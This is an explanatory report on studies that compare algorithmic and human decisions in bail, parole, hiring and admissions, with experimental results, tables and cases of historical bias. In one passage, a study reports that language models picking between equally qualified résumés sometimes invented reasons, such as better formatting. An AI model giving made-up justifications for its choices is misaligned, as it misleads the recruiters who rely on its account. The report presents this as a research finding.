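Kleinberg and colleagues simulated replacing judges with an algorithm, estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. In the simulation, the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly means missing a court date, the risk that New York judges were supposed to consider. The gains are large enough to take seriously, but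 no judge in the study followed the algorithm.

A judge could still say that he had other aims. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) developed a test that allows for this. As Rambachan explained in a 2022 draft, researchers don't know what decision-makers want or what information they have, so the test looks for choices that no consistent trade-off between the two kinds of error could explain.

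Imagine two groups of defendants who face the same charge but have different records. A judge releases some people from the first group, and half of them miss court. He also detains some people from the second group, though the decisions of more lenient judges show that at most 30% of them would have missed court. However much he worries about missed dates, he could have had fewer of them by detaining some of the first group and releasing the same number from the second. His choices make sense only if he has some other reason to treat the groups differently, so a researcher has to decide in advance which characteristics could give him such a reason.

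Rambachan applied the test to New York's judges and estimated that "at least 20%" make systematic mistakes about risk, in a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The true share could be higher, because a judge passes the test if their choices fit any set of aims, even an odd one. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) note in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a plain-language report on the same court system, that people generally find it hard to reason about probabilities and that experience on the bench doesn't make it easy. Finding that some judges predict badly does not show that a particular risk score would do better.

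### Letting in the people AI picks

A more direct solution is to accept some of the people whom AI picks and humans would reject, and then see how they do. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports such an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand old applications to predict from a résumé who would get an offer. The algorithm scored about 40,000 new applicants and flagged around 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. A random half of the 800 got an interview automatically. The other half went through human screening as usual, along with everyone the algorithm hadn't flagged. The interviewers didn't know about the experiment.

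Screeners working without the algorithm interviewed about 50% of the applicants it flagged. Automatic interviews raised this to about 80%, and the rest had already withdrawn. The screeners would have rejected the extra 30%, most often for a lack of qualifications. About 37% of these extra applicants passed their interviews and got an offer, or roughly 11 extra offers for every 100 flagged applicants. They were 14% more likely to pass than applicants whom both the algorithm and the screeners had chosen, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they added and deleted more lines of code per day, which is a crude measure of a programmer's work. Interviewers also rated them higher on leadership and cultural fit, which people are supposed to be good at judging, but not on general aptitude.

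Cowgill thinks the algorithm could learn this because the company's screeners had been inconsistent. If they had always rejected people from lesser-known colleges, the records would have contained no evidence that some of those people were good. A simple formula with few variables could reproduce 70% to 90% of the benefit, as Dawes would have expected, but finding the right weights might have been hard without building the complex model first.

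Cowgill also had screeners rate the flagged applicants, and found that their ratings added almost nothing to the algorithm's score in predicting who would pass. But the screeners knew the algorithm had approved these applicants, which probably influenced them. They agreed with it in 85% of cases, compared with 60% when they didn't know its decision.

The experiment is good evidence for using AI to add people to a shortlist. It is much weaker evidence for using AI to reject applicants, because the algorithm rejected nobody and people still screened the other 39,000 or so. The company also made an offer to everyone who passed, so nobody lost a place to an applicant the algorithm had picked. The 2020 paper is an unfinished draft, and some of the comparisons with human-only picks are left blank.

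*Behavioral Measures Improve AI Hiring* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2025) describes an experiment at a microfinance company in Kyrgyzstan. The economists surveyed the company's existing loan officers about traits such as patience and attitude to risk, then trained a model to predict from the answers who would perform well. Under the plan they registered in 2021, *Finding the best employees*, all applicants would take the survey and have the usual interviews. Managers would then choose whom to hire from half of the applicants and the AI would choose from the other half, with a target of at least 100 hires from each.

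*Improving AI Hiring*, a summary on the blog of the economists' research center, reports that the model correctly predicted for 69.7% of employees whether they would earn a bonus in their first year, up from 65.1% with demographic data alone. But in the hiring experiment, the AI was only "marginally more efficient" than the managers. Among people still employed when the company decided on bonuses, the AI's hires were significantly more likely to earn one. Limiting the comparison to those people reintroduces the problem of selective labels. If the AI's weak hires quit early while the managers' weak hires stayed, the AI's group would look better even if the AI had chosen no better.

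### A bail trial in which the judge did better

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that giving a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommendations based on a risk assessment made no difference to how often the judge was right. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses nine factors, covering age and criminal history, to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation to require cash bail or to release the defendant without it. In the trial, the judge received this recommendation in a random selection of cases.

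No defendant in the trial had the score decide alone, but the data still allow a comparison. In the 943 cases where the judge didn't see the recommendation, the decisions lined up like this:

| | PSA recommended release without cash bail | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash bail | 510 | 195 |
| Judge required cash bail | 89 | 149 |

The judge and the score disagree in 284 cases. In 195 of these, the judge released the defendant without cash bail, so the records show what the defendant did. In the other 89, nobody knows what the defendant would have done without the bail requirement. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated the best and worst results the score could have had, and used the random assignment to narrow the range. The score alone made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting both missed court dates and new violent crime.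 It tended to produce more false positives, meaning people who had to post cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to worse results.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the New York study. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from the city's own records and compared it with judges who jailed the same share of people. The PSA is a simple point scale, and following it in Dane County would have meant cash bail for 36% of defendants, compared with 25% under the judge. If most defendants would behave well anyway, a stricter rule will nearly always produce more false positives. Some of the score's poor results may therefore come from the county's cut-off, which is easier to fix than a bad ranking. A county that worried more about crime than about unnecessary bail might not consider the extra strictness an error.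 But a county that followed the PSA in every case would be using the cut-off as well as the ranking, and on these figures it would do worse than the judge.

### Interview scores and later jobs

The selective labels problem disappears if researchers can follow every applicant, including those who weren't hired. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to this, run from Monash University in Australia. The researchers advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and collected 1,019 recorded interviews. Professional recruiters and a widely used commercial AI tool scored each interview against the same criteria. About a year later, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn and found around 80% of them.

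The table shows how much more likely applicants were to have succeeded, in percentage points, for each standard deviation increase in their score.

| Outcome | AI score alone | Recruiter score alone | AI score, with both in the model | Recruiter score, with both in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Unemployed applicant found work | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |

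The AI score was clearly related to both outcomes, and the recruiters' score added nothing noticeable. However, the difference between the two scores was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers normally use. Neither score predicted much, with the AI score accounting for about 2% of the variation in who got a new job or role.

The AI tool read interview transcripts, without the voices or faces that recruiters could hear or see. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews. So a model that imitates human raters apparently predicted better than human raters did, as in Dawes's studies. Avery and colleagues found some likely reasons. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, their view of the first answer influenced their scores for later ones, and their ratings clustered together.

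Finding a job is also different from doing it well. People who give fluent interviews may get hired more often whether or not they turn out to be good employees. Most of America's biggest companies use this interview platform, so the AI tool's scores may have predicted who found work partly because other employers used the same tool when hiring.

More accurate scoring can't help an employer select applicants who drop out before they are scored. Of the applicants the researchers invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. When applicants only had to confirm that they were still interested, 85% did. Well-qualified people dropped out too. The cause seems to be the recorded format rather than AI judging, because completion was only three percentage points lower when applicants knew that AI would judge them, and that difference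 could easily be chance.

### How accurate criminal risk scores are

Studies of criminal risk scores usually report the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Suppose two people who reoffended had scores of 8 and 5, and three who didn't had scores of 7, 4 and 2. Pairing each person who reoffended with each person who didn't gives six pairs. The person who reoffended has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is five-sixths, or 0.83.

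The tools that courts use do worse than this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of nine sentencing tools, which found AUCs between 0.57 and 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Including smaller studies widened the range to between 0.42 and 0.82, the low end of which is worse than a coin toss. Another review, of six pretrial tools, found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. If a tool with an AUC of 0.70 compares a person who has the predicted outcome with one who doesn't, it ranks the wrong person as riskier about three times in ten.

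The AUC measures only the ranking. If a tool doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same, but a parole board that refused anyone above 40% would keep many more people in prison. Few of the studies check whether the estimated percentages are right. The AUC also doesn't show whether people would do better, since judges make yes-or-no decisions and don't normally score defendants. *Psychological AI*, an article on designing algorithms around human psychology, says that COMPAS predicts no more accurately than low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

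These figures mostly describe old technology. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one advanced machine learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. The other tools are generally point scales or similar formulas. In simulations, machine learning has only sometimes beaten such formulas, perhaps because the data usually consist of a few simple facts such as age and earlier convictions. A language model that reads a whole parole file has much more information, but none of these studies tested one.

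### Language models reading résumés

In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test with known right answers to check language models without outcome data. They used AI to write a résumé that met the requirements of each of 186 real job advertisements. They then made versions that lacked one to three of the required qualifications, or had one to three extra ones that the employer wanted. They gave a model two résumés and asked it to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

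The table shows how often nine models picked the better candidate. Where there are two figures, the result depended on which AI had written the résumés.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
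| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The low figures are less bad than they look, because at least 84% of the errors were refusals to choose for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. These models therefore seldom preferred the weaker candidate. If a company sends undecided cases to a recruiter, the refusals take extra time but don't make a good applicant lose the job. A company can't do this if it makes the model rank everyone.

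When candidates were equally qualified, the models should have declined to choose, but most picked someone in more than 10% of cases. Some invented a reason, such as better formatting when the formatting was much the same. The models also did worse on real résumés posted on Reddit. For software engineering jobs, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 97% to 92%.

Passing this test is a minimum requirement, because the better candidate in each pair has everything the other one has and more. Recruiters usually have to weigh one person's experience against another's degree. Castleman and colleagues didn't give the same pairs to recruiters, so the results don't show whether the models choose better than people. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer and larger models tended to do better, so current ones would probably score higher.

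### What would settle the question

An employer could find out whether AI selects better than people for a particular job by randomly assigning applicants to human-only, AI-assisted and AI-only selection and hiring the same share from each group. It would have to define success beforehand, including any other aims its recruiters have, count people who leave in the results, and use the same version of the AI throughout.

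Few employers hire enough people to test whether AI selects better than their recruiters do. Suppose 70% of recruiters' hires do well, and AI would raise that to 75%. An employer would need about 1,250 hires in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. With 100 in each, the target in the Kyrgyz experiment, it could reliably detect only a rise to about 86% or more. An advantage that looks marginal in an experiment of that size could be anything from nothing to a gain that matters to a large company.

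A comparison needs fewer hires if it concentrates on the applicants about whom recruiters and AI disagree. In the example of the 100 applicants, the 25 whom both picked and the 45 whom neither picked have no effect on which side does better. An employer could have recruiters and AI choose separately, then hire at random from the applicants whom only one of them picked. It would have to hire some people whom its recruiters had advised against.

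Parole boards could run only half of this random test. A board could release a random sample of the prisoners whom AI rates as safe but its members would have refused, and count the new arrests. For prisoners whom its members would release but AI rates as dangerous, a random test would mean keeping some in prison by lottery. The board could instead release them all as usual and count how many are arrested again.

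## What happens when recruiters work with AI or are replaced by it

Software that scores applicants accurately may not improve an employer's hires, because recruiters may ignore it or trust it too much. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving AI different parts of the recruiter's job. In one trial it graded written applications, and in others it interviewed applicants. An online experiment instead used simulated AI recommendations that the researchers had deliberately biased.

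### Grading applications for a teaching fellowship

The nonprofit Lead for Ghana hires university graduates to teach in underserved rural schools. Applicants answer six open questions, and an evaluator grades each answer from 1 to 6. Anyone who averages at least 3 goes on to an assessment center for in-depth interviews, and the people who score highest there get the jobs. In the summer of 2023, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott tested whether GPT-4 could do the first round of grading, an experiment they describe in *Automation with Generative AI?* (2025).

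The trial's registration, *Recruitment Screening with Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out four groups, to which a computer assigned applications at random:

- Evaluators graded the answers without AI.
- Evaluators entered their own grades, then saw GPT-4's and could revise theirs.
- Evaluators did the same, but also saw GPT-4's reasons.
- GPT-4's grades alone determined who went through.

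GPT-4 used the same criteria as the evaluators. Even in the AI-only group, it controlled only the first screening, because people ran the assessment center and made the final choice in every group. Under the plan, the nonprofit would not know which group an application had come from.

Awuah and colleagues found that hiring success rose by 11 percentage points, or 73%, when GPT-4 alone graded teaching applicants' answers. Those figures imply a rise from about 15% to about 26%. Showing GPT-4's grades to human evaluators improved neither hiring success nor productivity, because the evaluators systematically disregarded the grades. They thought GPT-4 couldn't identify which answers were signs of a good teacher, but the applicants it chose did better at the later stages than those the evaluators chose.

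Those later stages measure what the nonprofit's interviewers thought of the applicants, so they don't show who went on to teach well. GPT-4 may only have predicted whom the interviewers would like. The registration also named a different main outcome, the assessment center scores of the best candidates in each group, so the headline result isn't quite the one the economists planned to report.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. The economists hoped for at least 400 applications, or about 100 per group. With groups that small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 15% and 26% about one time in 20. A small trial could also miss a modest benefit from AI assistance.

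The evaluators may have been easy to outperform. They were often overburdened and didn't always read thoroughly, according to VoxDev's *How should development economists think about the future of AI?* (2025), an interview with Yanagizawa-Drott. An employer whose staff read every application carefully would probably gain less from automation. Still, the result fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that when AI outperforms people, people advised by it usually do worse than the AI alone.

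### Letting AI conduct the interview

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) tested AI as an interviewer while human recruiters made the hiring decisions. They worked with a recruitment firm that fills entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. They randomly assigned each eligible applicant to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applicants who were not given a choice. After each interview, a human recruiter evaluated it, looked at the applicant's standardized test score and decided whether to make an offer.

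Professional recruiters had not expected AI interviews to do better. But 9.73% of applicants assigned to an AI interviewer got an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, a relative increase of 12%. Job starts rose by 18% and the number of people still in the job after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract of an earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025).

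All three percentages are shares of everyone who applied, so the 17% rise in retention came from more people starting work, not from hires staying longer. From the same number of applicants, about 118 people started work after an AI interview for every 100 who started after a human interview. If 80 of the 100 were still there a month later, about 94 of the 118 were, which is also roughly 80%.

The likeliest explanation for the extra hires after AI interviews is that the human interviews had been missing suitable people. If the AI interviews had just made recruiters more generous, the extra hires should have been worse, and there is little sign that they were. They seem to have stayed about as long as the others, and the firm dismissed people at similar rates after both kinds of interview, according to Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?*, a podcast episode about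 the study. Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in productivity, but Zhao and Wei point out that only some hires had performance records, and that the three productivity measures covered different sets of workers and months.

The interview transcripts suggest why. Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI's interviews as having "controlled variance": they followed a consistent structure but still responded to what each applicant said. They also brought out more information relevant to the job. If one recruiter asks every applicant about handling angry customers, while a colleague runs out of time and skips the question, the difference between two applicants' interviews partly reflects who interviewed them. Inconsistent readers cause a similar problem when they score files, but inconsistent interviewing adds noise to the evidence itself, and careful scoring afterwards can't remove it.

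The link between structure and better outcomes is a correlation, because the economists randomized the interviewer, not the interview style. AI also differs from a recruiter in ways unrelated to its questions. For example, it can hold an interview whenever the applicant is free, so some applicants who would have dropped out while waiting for a person may have completed an AI interview.

That flexibility may also explain why applicants liked it. Given the choice, nearly 78% of about 14,000 applicants picked the AI, Shein (2025) reports in *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. The AI identified itself at the start of each call. The offer rate rose even though, according to Jabarian and Henkel's 2025 draft, about 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to AI, and another 7% of interviews had technical problems.

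In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Jabarian says applicants interviewed by AI reported gender discrimination half as often as those interviewed by a person. He thinks current voice AI suits high-volume jobs with structured interviews. Jabarian later took an advisory post at the partner firm, which is relevant when weighing his views on where to use the technology.

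### Giving recruiters a report on an AI interview

At the first screening, recruiters usually have little more than a résumé, and many applicants now write theirs with AI. In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) tested whether recruiters choose better when they also see the results of an AI interview. They ran two experiments on the platform of micro1, the company that developed the interview. Two of the four authors, Ali Ansari and Nima Yazdani, list micro1 as an affiliation.

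The interview takes 30 to 40 minutes and includes a short coding task for technical jobs. AI then rates the applicant on each required skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and puts the ratings in a report. Recruiters can open the video and transcript to check a rating, but they usually don't.

For the first experiment, the researchers advertised four junior technical jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to the AI interview. They then randomly split the 1,108 who completed it into two halves. Recruiters for one half saw the résumé and a keyword-based score of how well it matched the job. Recruiters for the other half also saw the AI report. A hiring manager interviewed everyone the recruiters shortlisted, without knowing which half they came from. Of the applicants shortlisted with the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it.

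The two shortlists had only 140 people on them, so the estimated gap of 17.5 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from about 1 point to 34. Of those 140 people, 32 missed the final interview and counted as failures. Adjusting for differences between the applicants, such as their résumé scores, raised the estimate to 28.7 points. Each recruiter worked under only one condition, so some of the gap could be due to one condition having better recruiters.

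The recruiters who saw the report chose a different kind of applicant. Their picks had résumé scores about 5.6 points lower on average, but were 25 percentage points more likely to have at least a mid-level rating in every skill. Résumé scores on the shortlists were bunched near the maximum of 96.5, so they did little to separate the top applicants.

For the second experiment, micro1 filled a junior front-end engineering job in its usual way. Of 34,493 applicants, 25,536 were invited to the AI interview, and the other 8,957 went straight to a recruiter. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group.

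| | AI interview first | Résumé only |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 25,536 | 8,957 |
| Completed the AI interview | 6,403 | – |
| Shortlisted | 35 | 35 |
| Passed the final interview | 19 | 12 |

The difference is seven people, and it isn't statistically significant without adjusting for the applicants' characteristics. The recruiters in the AI group also had a larger pool to choose from. In one simulation, that alone would have raised their pass rate by 4.5 points, and in another it made no difference.

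Recruiters could shortlist someone who had skipped the AI interview, but they concentrated on the only 287 people who had completed it and passed micro1's threshold. micro1's *Better Together* (2025), the company's summary of an earlier version, says that recruiters used only the AI report to decide who advanced, whereas the current paper says that they could also see résumés and match scores. Either way, the AI did much of the first screening, although the recruiters formally made the decision.

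The report seems to have helped because the interview tested the skills applicants claimed. About 21% of those who completed the interview got the lowest rating on at least one of the three required skills despite listing that skill on their résumé. An independent developer checked 60 of the interviews and agreed with the AI on 96.1% of 180 skill judgments. In the seven disagreements, the AI was more lenient.

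In older data from micro1, adding the interview ratings to résumé information raised the AUC for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. An interview adds less for experienced applicants because recruiters can look at their track record. Aka and colleagues therefore regard their experimental results, which come from junior technical jobs, as the upper end of what AI interviews can deliver. They have no data on how the people hired performed at work.

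### The cost to applicants

Three-quarters of the people micro1 invited to an AI interview never completed it, whereas most applicants in the Philippines who were offered a choice picked the AI. In the Philippines, the AI replaced an interview that applicants had to do anyway, while at micro1 it was an extra step before any recruiter had looked at the application.

Weaker applicants were not clearly more likely to drop out, though employers might hope they would be. Résumé scores, education, experience and gender together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out, and women were only slightly more likely to do so than men. After accounting for those characteristics, the researchers found that an applicant's predicted chance of passing made no clear difference to whether they dropped out.

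The researchers also looked up a sample of applicants on LinkedIn five months later. Among those who had completed the interview and failed it, 21% reported a new job, compared with 16% of those who hadn't completed it. Aka and colleagues think the people who completed it were more motivated to find work. But those people may also have had more free time, in which case an employer that treats completion as a sign of commitment would favor people without a demanding job or small children.

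The 6,403 applicants who completed the interview spent a total of about 4,170 hours on it. The researchers estimate that the interview cut the recruiters' work from about 160 hours to 82, saving roughly $4,300 in wages. So the applicants spent about 53 hours for every hour the recruiters saved, and nearly all of them got nothing for it.

### Following a biased recommendation

The trials so far used AI that its developers were trying to make accurate. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) instead gave people recommendations that they had deliberately biased by race. They asked 528 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations. Each time, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified and was included to disguise the study's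 purpose. Names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union indicated each candidate's race.

The researchers simulated the recommendations, which let them control how biased the recommendations were. Neutral recommendations favored no group, moderately biased ones copied preferences that audits had found in real models, and severely biased ones recommended candidates of only one race.

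| Recommendation | Whom people chose |
|---|---|
| None | All groups at about equal rates |
| Neutral | All groups at about equal rates |
| Moderately biased | More candidates from the group the AI favored |
| Severely biased | Candidates from the favored group up to about 90% of the time |

When the reviewers worked without AI, they treated white candidates and others equally. When they worked with it, they followed its recommendations whichever group it favored. Even some who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were influenced by them. An employer that relied on these reviewers to catch discrimination would have caught very little of it.

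Before they started, some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person connects racial groups with ideas such as high or low status. Taking the test made them 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the racial stereotype for the job. That is useful for a short test, but small compared with the effect of a severely biased recommendation. The study doesn't show whether the effect would last through a recruiter's working week.

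### Why people ignored one AI and followed another

The evaluators in Ghana threw away good advice, and Wilson's participants accepted bad advice. Their situations differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Evaluators in Ghana | Wilson's participants |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Grade one application at a time | Choose three of five candidates |
| When they saw the AI's view | After entering their own grade | Before choosing |
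| Possible signs of an AI error | A grade that looked wrong for the answer | A pattern across many choices |
| Stakes | Real teaching jobs | None for any real applicant |
| Experience | Assessed applicants for the nonprofit | Members of the public |

It probably matters a good deal when people see the AI's judgment. An evaluator who gives an answer a 2 and then sees that GPT-4 gave it a 5 has an opinion to defend, and the obvious conclusion is that GPT-4 got it wrong. Wilson's participants saw the recommendation before making a choice. They also had to choose among four equally good candidates, so the recommendation was an easy way to break the tie.

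Reviewers could not have detected the bias from a single set of résumés, because every recommended candidate was qualified and the files contained no mistakes. The bias became visible only when someone compared many decisions, which individual reviewers rarely do. Reviewers who are good at spotting a wrong grade may therefore be no help against discrimination.

Experience and real stakes may make people more willing to overrule AI, but not necessarily at the right times. Hoffman and colleagues studied experienced managers filling real jobs, and those who most often overruled the hiring test ended up with worse hires. Yanagizawa-Drott told VoxDev that most professions lack the feedback that sports coaches give athletes. An evaluator who never learns how rejected applicants would have done has no reason to revise a low opinion of the AI.

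The micro1 recruiters did use their AI's ratings, and they had a better reason to than the evaluators in Ghana, who had just read the answers that GPT-4 graded. The micro1 AI had asked candidates questions and set a coding task, so its report contained information the recruiters could not get from a résumé. Checking a rating meant watching an interview, so they had little choice but to trust the report or do without it.

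These experiments differ in too many ways at once for anyone to say how much each difference matters. They also measure different things. How often people follow advice shows how much it influences them, but not whether they use it well. Suppose a recruiter and an AI disagree about 30 applicants, and the AI is right about 18 of them. She gets 12 right if she never changes her mind and 18 if she always follows the AI. If she follows it 18 times, in 15 of the cases where it is right and 3 where it is wrong, she gets 24 right. If she instead picks the 18 cases at random, she gets only about 16 right on average.

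The evaluators in Ghana behaved much like the recruiter who never changes her mind. A similar count isn't possible for Wilson's study, because any three of the four qualified candidates were an equally good choice. Following the AI in that study made the selection discriminatory without making the hires worse.

Showing people the AI's reasons may not help them decide when to trust it. In Ghana, AI assistance didn't help even though some evaluators saw GPT-4's reasons. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) found that seeing the reasons may even lead people to neglect what only they know. The AI in that study rated candidates only on education and experience, each from 1 to 5, so a person who knows something else about a candidate is most useful when she doesn't simply accept the AI's reasoning.

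Asking recruiters how much they rely on AI is a poor substitute for an experiment. The 22 recruiting professionals interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) believed they kept the final authority, even though AI was shaping the information they judged. A recruiter who reads an AI summary of an interview may disagree with every AI recommendation and still never learn what the summary left out.

### A trial that could separate the causes

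An employer can't add the gains from these studies together. AI interviews helped recruiters in the Philippines, and AI grading beat human grading in Ghana, but nobody has shown that AI grading of AI interviews would be better still. If consistent interviews help recruiters mainly because their own scoring is erratic, they might help software that scores consistently less. They could also help it more, if it makes better use of the extra information they provide.

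A trial could find out by randomizing the two jobs separately:

| | Recruiter screens alone | Recruiter screens with AI advice | AI screens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human interview** | Current practice | Tests advice | Tests automated screening |
| **AI interview** | Tests the interview | Tests both together | Tests full automation up to the final round |

In the middle column, half of the recruiters would see the AI's score before forming their own view, and the other half would see it afterwards. That would show how much of the difference between Ghana and Wilson's study comes from timing. To measure whether recruiters follow advice when they should, the researchers could mix in invented applications with known answers and attach wrong advice to a few of them. Because these applications are invented, no real applicant would lose a job because of a planted error. Some of the planted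 advice should be biased across many files but not wrong about any single one.

The trial should randomize recruiters as well as applicants, and include enough recruiters that a few unusually good ones can't decide the result. Hiring the same share of applicants in each group would avoid the problem in Jabarian and Henkel's study, which needed further evidence to distinguish better selection from more lenient selection. The people who judge the hires' work should not know how each hire was selected.

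*AI Integration in Hiring* (Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial registered in August, randomizes both AI-assisted recruitment and whether applicants get training in using AI, which none of the other trials varied. The researchers plan to examine workplace performance as well as selection decisions. If training helps applicants write more impressive applications without making them better workers, a screening tool that works well now could get worse as more applicants learn to use AI.

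A trial to test whether AI interviews help AI screening more than they help human screening needs about four times as many hires as a trial to detect an equally large effect of the interviews alone. The firm in the Philippines made roughly 5,000 offers in its main comparison, so a company of that size could run much of this larger trial. Most employers would have to pool applicants with other firms that fill similar jobs.

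## What automated scoring has done in admissions

Universities have run few trials like these, but they have used automated scoring in real admissions decisions since around 1980. Some systems rejected applicants before anyone read their forms, while others only check a human reader's score. The system's role determines who can notice a mistake, and some systems were set up so that nobody could notice one.

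### A program that imitated its selectors

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year for 150 places, and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to choose the interviewees, hoping to save work and make the choices more consistent. He studied how his colleagues chose, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90% to 95% correlation with the selection panel's, according to Lowry and Macpherson's *A blot on the profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

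The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from surnames and birthplaces. High scores counted against applicants. The Commission for Racial Equality, then Britain's regulator for race discrimination, found that a non-European name added 15 points and being a woman added three on average. Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, discovered these penalties in November 1986, when he asked an administrator who was using the program to change an applicant's details. Collier (2020) recalls that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which was enough for an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection.

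Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the commission, which published its findings in February 1988. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination that may have kept as many as 60 applicants a year from getting an interview. A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings (Hansard, 1988).

The program's close match with the panel did not show that it was fair, because the panel had been discriminating too. Agreement is also a poor test for this kind of bias. Suppose a fair panel had otherwise shared the program's judgments and had the same number of interviews to give. It would have disagreed with the program about 120 of the 2,000 applicants (the 60 who lost an interview and the 60 who got one instead), so the two would still have agreed about 94% of them.

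Applicants never saw their scores, and interviewers met only the people who had passed. The staff who ran the program could have corrected it, but many of them didn't know what was in it. Collier says a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. Collier also says a junior administrator who raised the problem in 1984 was told to keep it confidential. The commission concluded that everyone involved in selection is responsible for finding out what such a program contains.

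Other London medical schools may have been more biased. *A Blot on the Profession* points out that about 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster. But the bias at St George's was built into numerical scores, so Collier could test for it by changing two answers.

### Ranking PhD applicants in Texas

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin started using a system called GRADE to decide how much attention each PhD application needed. Waters and Miikkulainen trained it on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012 and the committee's decisions on them (*GRADE*, 2013). It predicted whether the committee would admit a new applicant, gave the prediction as a score out of five, and listed the strongest and weakest parts of the file.

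| GRADE's score | Applicants in 2013 | What a reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Review the whole file |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A full review took about 20 minutes, and a check took about a fifth of that. Waters and Miikkulainen estimated that reviewing took 145 hours, when the old process would have taken 549, a saving of 74%. Their estimate leaves out 150 full reviews that committee members did against instructions. At 20 minutes each, those would raise the total to 195 hours and reduce the saving to about 64%.

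GRADE's predictions matched the committee's decisions for 87.1% of applicants. The committee admitted only 92 of the 588, so a system that rejected everybody would have matched 84.4% of the decisions. GRADE was more useful for finding weak applications, since it could identify about half of the people the committee rejected while flagging almost nobody the committee wanted. But reviewers saw its scores, and those who agreed with a score during a check didn't have to enter their own, so some of the agreement may reflect GRADE's influence.

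A low-scoring applicant's best chance was that the human reviewer would disagree with GRADE's score. Reviewers had instructions to look for information the model didn't have, such as publications, awards and the reputations of the letter writers. This was a sensible division of work, and reviewers did give middling scores to some files that GRADE had rated very low. But they first had to notice, in about four minutes, that the file deserved a full review. Steve Rolston, a physics chair at the University of Maryland, told Inside Higher Ed that knowing the algorithm's score would inevitably bias the reader.

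The department stopped using GRADE in early 2020, according to Texas Standard, but announced this only in December, after a PhD student criticized the system on Twitter. In a tweet quoted by the AI Incident Database, the department cited the risk of encoding bias. But a university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in data and software had made GRADE too hard to maintain.

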